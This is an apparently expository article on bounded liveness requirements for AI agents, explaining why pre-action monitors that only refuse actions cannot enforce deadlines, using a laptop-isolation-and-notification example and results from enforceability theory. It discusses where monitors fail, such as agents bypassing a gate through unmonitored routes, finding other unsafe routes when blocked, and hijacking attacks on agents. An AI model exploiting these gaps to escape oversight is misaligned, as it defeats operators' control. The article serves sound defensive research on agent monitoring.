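# Bounded Liveness Requirements and the Limits of Checking Actions Before They Run

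## Agents, traces and checks before an action

A bounded liveness requirement is a rule that an event must be followed by a further action within a fixed limit. For example, a company may let a software agent cut a suspicious computer off from the network on condition that the agent tells the computer's owner within ten minutes. Computer scientists call a requirement a liveness requirement when it concerns what a system must do, rather than what it must avoid, and call it bounded when it has a deadline.

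The subject has become practical with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email, moving money or changing a server's settings. Many safeguards for these agents inspect each action just before it happens and either allow or refuse it. Such a safeguard can stop a wrong action, but it has nothing to refuse when the agent fails to take a required action (an omission). How serious this limit is, and what other mechanisms can do about it, depends on a few definitions from the theory of program monitoring, most of which predate language models.

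### The agent cycle

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as "send email" with an address and a message. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes its next call based on that result. The cycle repeats until the model ends it by returning a final answer instead of a call.

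*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes this cycle in notation. The agent starts from a user's instruction *u* and a state *s*ᵢ, which summarises what it has learned so far. A policy function Δ, in practice the language model, picks the action *a*ᵢ = Δ(*u*, *s*ᵢ). The action yields an observation, which a perception function turns into the next state *s*ᵢ₊₁. A run is a chain of states joined by actions, from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ. The agent affects the outside world only when the software executes an action, so a natural place for a safeguard is between choosing *a*ᵢ and executing it.

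AgentSpec is a small language for writing safeguards, including ones that run before an action. Each rule names an event that activates it, a list of conditions and a response. In one example, a user asks the agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son, who receives money regularly. The agent could one day pick a different Bob, so the rule activates before any transfer, tests whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, pauses the agent until the user confirms. Such a rule is a pre-action check, a test that permits or refuses a proposed action before anyone carries it out. AgentSpec rules can also activate when the agent finishes, and they can go beyond checking by carrying out an action the rule's writer chose.

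FORGE, a more recent system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), is a monitor that runs beside an existing agent and applies a policy written in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from given ones. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links showing which events may depend on which others. When the agent proposes a protected action, FORGE suspends the call and collects the relevant facts: the action's arguments, the identity behind the request, and the earlier events that may have led to it. The Datalog engine then derives a verdict. A denial overrides a permission, and a default applies if the engine derives neither. FORGE releases permitted actions to the tool. When it withholds an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which may retry or try something else. In customer-service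 tests, the median time for a verdict was under a millisecond.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) formally defines its monitor as a function that takes the intercepted event and the trace so far and returns "allow" or "deny". The agent's reasoning and intentions are not inputs. A single request to fetch a web page may break down into several events, and the monitor allows or denies each one. The proof that the monitor works covers any sequence of proposals, so it requires no assumption about how the language model behaves, though it does require the assumption that the monitor intercepts everything relevant and interprets it correctly.

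A blocking monitor is one that can only refuse actions or stop the run. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) distinguishes truncation automata, which halt the program at the first forbidden action, from suppression automata, which can drop that action and let the program continue. FORGE's denials resemble suppression, since the agent keeps working after a refusal.

### Traces, safety and liveness

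Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what came before it. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results in one run, with clock ticks where time matters. A prefix is any initial part of a trace. A monitor that works during a run must base its decisions on a prefix alone.

Formal models differ in what they include in a trace, and the difference is large for deadlines. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a trace contains actions and their data but no clock ticks. Time can appear only as a label on an action, such as the day of a payment. If an agent does nothing, the trace is the same whether an hour passes or a second.

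A requirement, usually called a property in the literature, is the set of traces that comply with it. The standard division of properties into safety and liveness comes from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which formalized the older idea that safety means "nothing bad happens" and liveness means "something good happens". In the paper, an execution is an infinite sequence of program states, and if the program ends, its last state repeats forever.

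A property *P* is a safety property if every execution that violates *P* has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into *P*. The violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being inside a critical section (code reserved for one process at a time) simultaneously. Once both are inside, the execution has violated mutual exclusion, whatever either process does later.

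A property *P* is a liveness property if every finite prefix α has an infinite continuation β such that the whole execution αβ belongs to *P*. Termination is an example, since a program that has not finished yet may still finish. Guaranteed service, under which every request eventually receives an answer, is another, since the answer can still come however long a request has waited.

A practical test for telling safety properties from liveness properties is whether a finite trace can already have broken the rule beyond repair. The rule "never isolate a machine without approval", where isolating means cutting the machine off from the network, is a safety property. If the agent isolates a laptop without earlier approval, no later approval can repair the trace. The rule "whenever the agent isolates a machine, it eventually notifies the owner" is a liveness property. Even if the agent performs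 a thousand other actions after the isolation, the trace can still be repaired, because the next event may be the notification. This rule is rather weak protection for the owner, since a message three weeks later would satisfy it.

Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Approval will eventually arrive, and no isolation happens before it does" combines a promise with a prohibition. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed rule always splits into these two parts. The only property in both classes is the set of all executions, which excludes nothing. Despite its name, a bounded liveness requirement may not be a liveness property, because a missed deadline can put a finite trace beyond repair if the trace records time.

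### Attempts and effects

If an agent tries to isolate a laptop and is refused, the laptop has not been isolated. Ferrando (2026) explains in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* why a monitor must distinguish attempts from completed effects. The refused request belongs in the audit history, which records what the agent tried, but not in the sequence of completed effects.

Suppose a monitor tracks attempted actions and permanently reports a violation after the first unapproved request. If the surrounding software blocks every action while the monitor reports a violation, the agent can do nothing for the rest of the run, even after a proper approval arrives. An operator may want that, but the later requests are not unsafe. Ferrando's alternative checks only whether adding the proposed effect to those already completed would break the rule. Such a gate can refuse to isolate a laptop at 13:50 and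 permit it at 13:58, after a manager has approved. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal is no substitute, because it may also erase an approval or revocation that still applies.

For the gate to guarantee anything about effects, four conditions must hold in Ferrando's analysis:

- every effect passes through the gate;
- decisions and effects happen one at a time, so that the gate tests the real history;
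- the gate rejects every candidate that would break the rule;
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor, actually holds the action back.

The proof is by induction. The empty history complies with the safety rule. A blocked request leaves the history unchanged, and a released request has passed the test, so the history still complies after each step. In practice, a system can easily fail to meet the proof's conditions. Software that is only notified when a tool runs can log the action or raise an alarm, but the effect may already have occurred by then. An agent with a second, unmonitored route to the network can bypass the gate.

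### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues set two standards for a monitor. It is sound if every run it lets through complies with the requirement, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already comply. Ray adopts a strict version of transparency for agents, under which the gate may not block or alter any action of a compliant run. The strictness makes sense for tools with irreversible effects, since a gate that releases a payment cannot take it back after seeing what follows.

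Soundness alone does not make a monitor useful. A monitor that refuses every action is sound for the rule about approval, because the record of effects complies at the start and each refusal leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning covers any safety property that some run could satisfy, as long as only actions enter the trace. But this monitor also blocks every properly approved isolation, every log query and every email. Ligatti and colleagues use the term conservative enforcement for a mechanism that guarantees soundness but not necessarily transparency, and they note that a monitor that outputs nothing would qualify. A monitor that permits everything is perfectly transparent but unsound for any rule the agent might break.

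Real systems fall between these extremes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions meant to hijack them, Palumbo and colleagues found that one FORGE policy cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. Some of this loss may not be a failure of transparency, because transparency is relative to the written policy, and a policy may forbid things the user legitimately wanted. But FORGE also records a dependency between events wherever one might exist, so it can refuse an action that the policy would allow given the true history.

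A sound and transparent monitor also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and the survey calls for replication. Still, the result suggests that counts of blocked actions are a poor guide to what an agent achieves.

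### Isolating a machine and notifying its owner

Suppose a company uses an agent to respond to security alerts. The agent can read logs, open tickets, send messages and isolate a machine. Isolation keeps malicious software from spreading but interrupts the work of whoever uses the machine. The company adopts two rules. The agent must never isolate a machine without approval, and after isolating one it must notify the owner within ten minutes. The isolation is the second rule's trigger, the notification is its required action and ten minutes is its horizon. Each isolation opens an obligation, which stays pending until the agent discharges it or the time runs out.

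The approval rule suits a pre-action check well because the check needs only past events and can prevent a violation by refusing the action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states the rule's general form, that an irreversible action on any object requires a prior approval for it. When the agent proposes to isolate laptop 7, the check searches the trace for an approval of that isolation and refuses the proposal if it finds none.

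The trace must contain the right evidence. Model output saying that someone approved the action is not evidence of approval, and an approval for laptop 6 must not count for laptop 7. Ferrando tested a comparable rule, which required an agent to have approval for an incident before sending a report about it. The test used eight constructed requests, six unsafe and two legitimate. With full information, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and permitted both legitimate ones. When Ferrando removed the labels that tied approvals to incidents, one unsafe report went out. When the monitor received no record of approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. If the evidence is reliable and the gate cannot be bypassed, the check is enough to enforce the approval rule soundly and transparently.

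The notification rule fares differently, even in a run where the agent proposes nothing objectionable:

| Time | Event | Response of the pre-action check |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | A manager approves the isolation of laptop 7 | None; the approval enters the trace |
| 14:00 | The agent proposes to isolate laptop 7 | Permits it, on the strength of the approval |
| 14:02 | The agent proposes to read the laptop's logs | Permits it |
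| 14:05 | The agent proposes to open a ticket | Permits it |
| 14:10 | Ten minutes have passed without a message to the owner | None; there is no proposal |

Every decision in the right-hand column is correct under the approval rule, but the owner still does not know why the laptop has lost its connection. *Kairos* (2026) observes that monitors that can only release or refuse must decide when the agent proposes an effect. The agent has proposed no effect at 14:10, so such a monitor has nothing to release or refuse.

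## What a bounded liveness requirement says

The notification rule for isolated laptops is one instance of a general formula:

G(p → F≤k q)

Here *p* is the trigger, *q* is the required action and *k* is the horizon. G means "at every moment of the run", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "at this moment or some later one", with ≤k limiting how much later. The whole formula means that whenever *p* happens, *q* happens within *k* units.

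G and F come from temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Standard temporal logic can express the order of events but not the time between them. For example, it cannot state that a repair must follow any problem within five minutes (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017, *Timed Temporal Logics*). Metric temporal logic, which researchers developed around 1990 for real-time systems, can state this because it attaches time limits to the operators. Engineers often call the resulting formula bounded response. *Bounded Response*, a page that presents it as a reusable pattern, gives an example close to the laptop rule: whenever a machine assumes that it has a malfunction, the user learns of it within 11 time units.

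If time advances in whole units, F≤k is only an abbreviation. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi write it out in *From Liveness to Promptness* (2007) using the operator X, which means "at the next moment". F≤2 q becomes q ∨ X(q ∨ X q), where ∨ means "or". This formula is true if *q* happens now, at the next moment, or at the one after that.

The formula settles some details that the English sentence leaves open. A run with no isolation complies, because the arrow requires nothing unless *p* happens. A warning sent before the isolation does not count, since F covers only times from the isolation onward. A message sent exactly at the limit counts.

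The horizon *k* is a constant, which can be too rigid. A company might allow thirty minutes for a laptop but only five for a payment server. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) deals with such a case in a driving simulator connected to real security hardware, where the time allowed for a decision depends on data recorded with the request. Because the bounds in metric temporal logic are constants, the software computes the absolute deadline when the request is made and stores it in the event. The check then compares two recorded times. In the laptop example, the isolation event would include the entry "notify by 14:10".

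### Minutes, steps and the end of the task

An operator can set the horizon as a number of minutes, a number of agent steps or the end of the task. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools, uses the end of the task. Its requirements can include obligations the agent must meet before it calls "done", which ends the interaction.

The choice can change the verdict on the same run:

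| Time | Steps since the isolation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 0 | The agent isolates laptop 7 |
| 14:01 | 1 | The agent starts a malware scan, which runs until 14:12 |
| 14:13 | 2 | The agent notifies the owner |
| 14:14 | 3 | The agent declares the task finished |

This run violates "within ten minutes" but satisfies both "within five steps" and "before the task ends". An agent that reads seven short log files in forty seconds and then writes to the owner satisfies "within ten minutes" but violates "within five steps".

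Minutes are the natural unit when a person is waiting, but the monitor then needs a clock or at least reliable timestamps, which are often missing. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed recorded runs from three agent benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for a version of metric temporal logic that also handles data. The recordings have no timestamps, so nobody can use them to check a ten-minute rule.

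A time limit counted in steps needs no clock, but it does need a definition of a step. In one of Ferrando's experiments, an agent may repair a system only if approval came at most six monitor steps earlier and a backup checkpoint at most three. The monitor counts one step when a tool request arrives for a decision and another when the tool finishes successfully, so an ordinary successful call takes two steps. The count also depends on which events reach the monitor. Ferrando points out that if a filter discards diagnostic events, an old approval looks more recent. By the same reasoning, a filter would lengthen a five-step deadline for a notification, even though the rule stayed the same.

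Using the end of the task as the deadline requires neither a clock nor a step count, but it largely lets the agent control when the deadline arrives. An agent that keeps working for three days has three days to notify the owner, and if it never finishes the task, it can't break the rule. This deadline suits duties such as deleting temporary files, where a delay harms nobody as long as the work gets done.

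### The countdown monitor

A monitor for the formula can be very simple. It keeps a timer for each open obligation and follows three instructions:

- when the trigger happens, start a timer at *k* + 1;
- at every clock tick, subtract one from each running timer, and report a violation if a timer reaches zero;
- when the required action happens, clear the timers of the obligations it discharges.

The extra unit follows the time-counting convention in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012). In the paper's example, a delivery must follow every request within three time units, and the system sends the monitor a tick after each unit. After a request and three ticks with no delivery, the trace still complies, because the delivery may come before the fourth tick. If it doesn't, the fourth tick makes the violation certain.

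Counting in whole ticks loses some precision. With one tick per minute, the monitor for the laptop rule never reports a violation too early, but it can accept a notification that comes almost eleven minutes after the isolation. A tick every second reduces this error to less than a second.

Now suppose the agent isolates two laptops a few minutes apart. Each event in the table happens just after that minute's tick, except in the last row, where the event is the tick.

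| Time | Event | Timer for laptop 7 | Timer for laptop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent isolates laptop 7 | 11 | – |
| 14:04 | The agent isolates laptop 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 14:08 | The agent notifies the owner of laptop 7 | cleared | 7 |
| 14:15 | Clock tick | – | 0: violation |

Whether the message at 14:08 should have cleared both timers depends on what *p* and *q* stand for. If *p* is "the agent isolates some machine" and *q* is "the agent notifies some owner", the message discharges both obligations because it comes within ten minutes of each isolation. The monitor then needs only one timer, for the oldest open obligation, because that obligation always expires first and any notification clears all of them.

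The company presumably wants each owner to hear about the right machine, so the formula has to name the machine: for every machine *m*, whenever the agent isolates *m*, it notifies the owner about *m* within ten minutes. The table uses this version. If one person owns both laptops, a single message can still satisfy both obligations, provided it mentions both laptops and the trace records that. If the agent isolates laptop 7 twice, even this formula allows a single message after the second isolation, provided it is sent within ten minutes of the first. A company that wants a message for each isolation has to give every isolation its own identifier and require the message to include it.

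This bookkeeping matters more when an agent handles several incidents at once. Ferrando's software does not separate interleaved tasks automatically, so whoever deploys it must add monitor state for each task.

Keeping one timer and restarting it at every trigger is a mistake, because the monitor can miss violations. An agent that isolated another machine every nine minutes and never wrote to anyone would keep resetting the timer, and the monitor would never report a violation.

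### Pending, discharged and violated

A pending obligation becomes discharged if the required action happens in time and violated if the timer runs out first. Neither outcome changes later. If the owner of laptop 8 gets a message at 14:20, the message is still useful and belongs in the log, but the obligation remains violated.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) builds this life cycle into a policy system. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine only if it accepts an obligation to notify the chief information security officer. When the agent proposes the installation, the policy system permits it and includes the obligation in the tool's result, so that the language model receives it. A separate component registers the obligation with a deadline and escalates if the agent does not fulfill it. According to the paper, Rego and Cedar,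 two established policy languages, have no construct for obligations.

*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) keeps a fuller record of each obligation when work passes between several agents, recording who is responsible, who may resolve the obligation, when it starts, when it is due and what counts as discharging it. An authorised actor must produce the required effect, for the same item, after the start and no later than the deadline. The obligation can also be postponed if the policy permits delay and the record names an owner, a condition and a strictly later deadline. G(p → F≤k q) does not allow postponement, so a company that wants it needs a different rule.

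The same paper treats an obligation that is not yet due as pending. An obligation is absent only if the policy establishes that nobody has the responsibility. Confusing the two could lead to a missed obligation at a handover. Suppose one agent isolates laptop 7 at 14:00 and passes the case on at 14:05. A summary that lists only overdue items would leave out the pending notification, and the next agent would have no reason to send it.

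If the agent stops at 14:05 without having notified the owner, there are several defensible verdicts a monitor could report. Basin and colleagues require the delivery only "provided the system does not stop in the meanwhile", so a run that stops early complies. A stricter reading of F requires the action to appear somewhere in the trace, so the stopped run fails. Ferrando describes a scheme with a third verdict, inconclusive, and warns that a run with no violation so far does not necessarily satisfy the property.

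For the laptop rule, the most informative report is probably that the notification was pending when the agent stopped. The deadline still applies after the agent stops, so if the monitor keeps running, it will report a violation at 14:11 unless somebody else notifies the owner and the rule accepts that. If the recording ends at 14:05, the verdict stays open.

An evaluation may check for unfulfilled obligations when the run ends. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) introduces ObligationBench, a benchmark for guard models, which review an agent's behaviour. The guard model has to identify the obligations that a coding agent has left unfulfilled at the end of its run. Some runs leave none, so the benchmark also tests for false alarms. It in effect uses the horizon "before the task ends", whatever deadline the agent's principal had in mind.

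### Why a deadline turns liveness into safety

"The agent eventually notifies the owner" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "the agent notifies the owner within ten minutes", formally makes it a safety property. Although the rule demands an action, once a trace contains an isolation followed by eleven ticks and no notification, no continuation can make it comply. Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety requires violations to be irreparable in this way.

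The same change occurs in the older problem of denial of service, where a user cannot get access to a resource. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) compares two definitions of availability. If availability means that the system never denies a user a resource forever, it is not a safety property, because access may still come after any finite wait. Virgil Gligor's 1984 definition, as Schneider reports it, rules out every denial longer than a Maximum Waiting Time, a number of seconds fixed beforehand. This version is a safety property, because once a denial has lasted longer than the maximum, nothing that happens later can repair the trace.

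The argument assumes that time keeps moving. Otherwise, an infinite trace could have the agent isolate a laptop and then read log files forever without another clock tick. The owner would never get a message, yet no finite part of the trace would show a missed deadline, so the ten-minute rule would not be purely a safety property.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, deals with this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. He observes that the standard classification fits real-time properties badly because time has an implicit "liveliness", which shifts properties towards safety. Ordinary response is a classical liveness property, whereas bounded response "has many characteristics of safety". Basin and colleagues build the condition into their model by admitting only infinite traces with infinitely many ticks and the finite prefixes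 of those traces. This excludes traces in which the clock freezes forever, so their delivery rule is a safety property.

The monitor must also be able to detect that time has passed. If actions have timestamps but there are no ticks, it can detect a missed deadline only at the next action, or never if the agent takes no further action. Bouyer and colleagues show that whether a formula holds can depend on whether the system is observed continuously or only at events. In their example, a system starts in state *a* at time 0 and moves to state *c* at time 3.2. The formula F≤2 F c requires a moment within the next two time units from which *c* is eventually reached. Continuous observation includes many such moments, but the formula is false when only events are observed, because no event occurs between 0 and 3.2.

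Basin and colleagues also compare which event makes a violation final. It is a login under a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, but a clock tick under the delivery rule. No monitor can refuse a tick, so refusals cannot enforce the deadline even though the requirement is classified as safety.

### What the bound buys and what it costs

A bound makes it possible to detect a missed duty. No log, however long, can show that an agent has failed in a duty to notify the owner eventually. With a ten-minute limit, a countdown monitor can report which machine the duty concerned and when the time ran out.

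The drawback is that someone must choose *k*, which the formula does not determine. If the limit is too short, the monitor reports agents that were about to notify the owner. If it is too long, the owner has spent an hour looking for a broken cable before anyone learns of the omission. Ferrando says that the experiment's limits of six and three steps are illustrative, and that a real deployment needs limits derived from its own requirements and way of counting.

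*Bounded Response* lists transitivity among the pattern's theorems, which means that chained deadlines add up. If the agent opens a ticket within four minutes of every isolation, and the ticket system emails the owner within five minutes of every new ticket, the owner gets an email within nine minutes of the isolation. This makes the overall limit a little easier to choose, because a company can calculate it from parts it has measured.

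Kupferman and colleagues point out that designers may not know the bound in advance, because it can depend on a system that does not exist yet or can change when the system changes. A large bound can also make the formal description of the requirement very large. For example, a ten-minute bound in one-second units is F≤600, which expands to six hundred nested "next" operators. A running monitor needs only a counter, but a tool that analyses every possible behaviour of a design may have to represent each value of that counter separately. Designers therefore commonly write plain "eventually" when they mean "soon enough".

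### Fairness, termination and promptness

Several other requirements also concern things that must happen and are easy to confuse with deadlines. One is fairness, which concerns recurring opportunities. For example, a process that keeps asking for a resource must keep getting it. In the laptop case, a fairness rule might require that if the mail server is available infinitely often, the agent uses it at some point to write to the owner, and no finite trace can violate that rule.

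Termination requires only that the run ends. An agent can terminate at 14:05 without notifying anyone. It can also notify the owner at 14:05 and then keep watching the network indefinitely, which satisfies the ten-minute rule but not termination.

The requirement most similar to a deadline is that a system act within some unstated bound. Kupferman and colleagues call this promptness and add an operator for it, "prompt eventually", to temporal logic. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if there is one number *k* such that the formula holds in every run when *k* is the longest wait allowed. This is stronger than "eventually", which lets the wait vary from run to run with no upper limit.

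They illustrate the difference with a system of three states. In the first state a signal is on, and the system may stay there indefinitely. If it leaves, it passes through a state where the signal is off and then reaches a final state where the signal stays on for good. Every run eventually reaches a point after which the signal is always on. But for any proposed limit *k*, some run waits in the first state for *k* steps before moving on, and so reaches that point too late. The system therefore satisfies the "eventually" version but is not prompt. An agent could behave the same way if it may retry a failed login to the mail server any number of times before it writes to the owner, even if every run ends with a message.

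Promptness is a property of a whole system, so a monitor watching one run cannot refute it. Even if the owner has waited an hour, the common bound may be two hours. Kupferman and colleagues check promptness on a finite model of the system, without searching for *k*. They divide each run into stretches of alternating colour and require every promised event to happen within two stretches. Because the model has finitely many states, they can then show that there is a common limit on the length of the stretches. The check is in the same complexity class as the check for ordinary temporal logic. It can show a designer that some bound exists, but someone still has to set the ten-minute limit for the owner of laptop 7.

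## Why a monitor that can only refuse cannot meet a deadline

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider proved that a monitor whose only response is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. The theorem does not imply that such a monitor can enforce every safety property, and it cannot enforce deadlines. The ten-minute notification rule is therefore beyond it, even though the rule is a safety property, since nothing later in the trace can make up for a missed deadline.

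### Schneider's theorem and its caveat

The theorem covers mechanisms that watch the steps of a running program and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Safeguards for AI agents often refuse a single action instead and let the agent try another. Schneider concludes that giving the monitor this option would not change which policies it can enforce.

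The proof relies on three limits of such a monitor. First, it observes only one run, so the policy must classify each run on its own. A ban on secret data influencing public output is not such a policy, because detecting the influence requires comparing runs with different secrets. Second, the monitor has no access to future steps. If the run so far violates the policy, the monitor must stop it at once, even if further steps would bring it into compliance, because the program might end before taking them. Every continuation of a rejected prefix is therefore rejected too. Third, the monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps. Every violating run therefore has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

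This argument doesn't guarantee that the monitor can prevent the event that completes a violation. When discussing implementation, Schneider notes that termination works only if the monitor has enough control over the program to stop further events from entering the trace. His counterexample is the availability policy with a Maximum Waiting Time in seconds. Checking it requires a trace that records time, so the trace grows whenever time advances, whether or not the program does anything. He writes, "While individual clocks might be stopped, the passage of time cannot be stopped", and concludes that no mechanism in his class can enforce the policy. If the maximum is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

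### Controllable and observable events

Basin and colleagues built this caveat into the theory in 2012 and published a journal version in 2013. They divide the events in a trace into controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, and only observable events, which it can see but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable. For most monitors, an administrator's decision to give somebody a new role is also only observable, although a monitor can take the new role into account when it checks later requests.

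The monitor intercepts each event before it happens and tests whether it would violate the policy. If a controllable event would violate the policy, the monitor terminates the system. If the event is only observable, the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it. The paper also describes a version closer to a pre-action check, in which the system requests permission for each controllable action and may propose another if refused. For observable events, the system only notifies the monitor.

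The same division applies to AI agents. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which develops a formal semantics of justified reliance on AI systems, allows a safeguard only to suppress events that the system controls, based on information that it observes. Its model of a guarded run keeps every uncontrolled step, including changes in the outside world, and removes only the controlled steps that the safeguard rejects. In the laptop example, the isolation and the notification are controllable because the monitor can refuse either, but the ticks are not. "Controllable" means only that the monitor can prevent the event, so a monitor that can block a notification may be unable to send one.

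With this division, Basin and colleagues define enforceability exactly. They start from a set *U* of traces that could occur at all, a set *O* of observable events and a policy *P*, which is the set of compliant traces. *P* is enforceable if there is a program *M* that judges finite traces and meets four conditions:

- whenever the monitor has permitted a trace and one more event arrives, *M* reaches a verdict;
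- if that event is only observable, the verdict is "accept";
- the runs the monitor lets through are exactly the runs in *U* that comply with *P*;
- *M* accepts the empty trace, so the system complies before it has done anything.

The exact agreement condition combines soundness and transparency. It requires that cl(trunc(*A*)) ∩ *U* = *P* ∩ *U*, where *A* is the set of traces that *M* accepts. The operation trunc keeps only the traces in *A* whose prefixes are all in *A*, because a monitor that rejected an earlier prefix would already have stopped the run. The operation cl then adds the infinite traces whose finite prefixes all remain. Soundness is the inclusion ⊆, and transparency is the inclusion ⊇.

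The condition about observable events separates this definition from Schneider's setting. A "reject" verdict on a clock tick would be useless, so the definition does not allow one.

### The login rule and the delivery rule

Basin and colleagues apply the definition to two rules from the previous section. The login rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and the delivery rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request unless the system stops first. Failures and ticks are only observable, while logins, requests and deliveries are controllable.

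The login rule is enforceable because only a login can violate it, and the monitor can refuse any login that comes too early. When the monitor observes a failure, it refuses every login until it has counted more than three ticks. It does not need to prevent the failure or the ticks.

The delivery rule is not enforceable. Suppose a program *M* meets all four conditions, and consider a request followed by three ticks. This trace complies with the rule because the delivery may still come before the next tick, so transparency requires *M* to accept it and every prefix of it. If a fourth tick arrives, *M* must accept the longer trace too, because ticks are only observable. But a request followed by four ticks without a delivery violates the rule, so *M* accepts a violating trace, which contradicts soundness.

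The proof holds however *M* makes its decisions, even if it stores the entire trace and detects, at the fourth tick, exactly which request went unanswered. Basin and colleagues repeat the argument for traces that record time as timestamps instead of separate ticks. In such a trace, an entry at time 4 that contains no controllable action can directly follow a request at time 0. That entry turns a compliant trace into a violating one in a single step.

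Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent can make a policy unenforceable even when no clock is involved. In another of the paper's examples, a system must respond to a failure by undoing its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor that can prevent failures can enforce this policy, but one that can only observe them cannot, because a new failure may occur halfway through the undoing and violate the policy.

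### Safety with events that the monitor cannot refuse

Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, so the ordinary definition cannot explain why only one of them is enforceable. Basin and colleagues therefore generalise it. Write σ[*i*] for the first *i* events of a trace σ (or the whole of σ if it is shorter), Σ* for the set of all finite traces, and Σ∞ for the set of all finite and infinite ones. A policy *P* is (*U*, *O*)-safety if every trace σ in *U* satisfies the following:

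σ ∉ *P* → ∃*i*: σ[*i*] ∉ Σ*·*O* and ∀τ ∈ Σ∞: σ[*i*]τ ∉ *P* ∩ *U*

In words, every violating trace must have a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, and this prefix must not end with an event that the monitor can only observe. The first condition comes from Alpern and Schneider's definition, and the second, written σ[*i*] ∉ Σ*·*O*, is added to it.

Violations of the login rule pass this test, because the prefix that ends with the premature login is irreparable and the login is controllable. The delivery rule fails it. A trace of a request followed by four ticks is irreparable, but it ends with a tick, which is not controllable, and a delivery can still repair any shorter prefix. No prefix of this trace meets the definition, so the delivery rule is not (*U*, *O*)-safety. If the system attempted a login after the fourth tick, the trace would have an irreparable prefix that ends with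 a controllable event, but the customer would already have waited too long. The rule would still fail the test, because the definition applies to every violating trace, including the one that ends at the fourth tick.

A theorem in the same paper gives three conditions for enforceability that, unlike Schneider's condition, are sufficient as well as necessary. It applies when a program can decide which finite traces belong to *U*. The policy must be (*U*, *O*)-safety, a program must be able to decide which finite traces still have a compliant continuation, and the empty trace must comply. A deadline policy meets the second and third conditions, because a countdown solves the decision problem and the empty trace contains no requests, but it is not (*U*, *O*)-safety.

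If every event is controllable, *O* is empty and the added clause has no effect. Schneider's theorem concerns this special case, with all traces admitted to *U*. Ray's more recent result for AI agents also concerns this case. Ray proves that a gate in front of irreversible tool calls can enforce exactly those safety policies that its memory can represent, except the empty policy, which no run satisfies. This is consistent with the result about deadlines, because Ray's traces contain only actions, not clock ticks, and the gate can replace any action with one that has no effect.

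The theorem also lets a designer test a rule before deploying it. The delivery rule can be drawn as a small diagram whose states record how many ticks have passed since the oldest open request. In one state, another tick leads to rejection, and the monitor can observe ticks but not prevent them, so the rule is not enforceable. The check is easy for a deterministic diagram like this one. Basin and colleagues show that deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete for rules written as finite automata and EXPSPACE-complete for rules in their version of metric temporal logic. An algorithm can therefore always decide whether such a rule is enforceable, but it may need a great deal of memory if the rule is large.

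### The argument as four premises

The proof also applies to the laptop rule if the isolation replaces the request, the notification replaces the delivery, and ten ticks replace three. Comparing a run that complies with one that does not shows this most clearly. As before, there is one tick a minute, and the isolation happens just after the tick at 14:00.

| Time | Run in which the agent complies | Run in which the agent does not comply |
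|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent isolates laptop 7 | The agent isolates laptop 7 |
| 14:01 to 14:10 | Ten ticks, no proposals | Ten ticks, no proposals |
| Between 14:10 and 14:11 | The agent notifies the owner | No proposal |
| 14:11 | Tick; the obligation is already discharged | Tick; the obligation is violated |

The runs are identical until after the tick at 14:10, so a monitor that decides on the past must treat them identically until then. It may not stop the compliant run, so it must permit the isolation in both. By the time the runs differ, the agent in the right-hand column has proposed nothing that the monitor could refuse, and the next event is a tick. The argument uses four premises:

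- the monitor cannot block the passage of time;
- the monitor cannot perform the required action;
- the monitor must not stop or alter a compliant run;
- the monitor knows only the past.

Each of them is necessary, because a suitable monitor exists as soon as any one is false.

If the monitor could refuse the clock's tick to 14:11, it could hold the time at 14:10 until the agent wrote to the owner. A monitor cannot stop real time, but it can do something close when the limit is counted in agent steps, because it can refuse the step that would exceed the limit.

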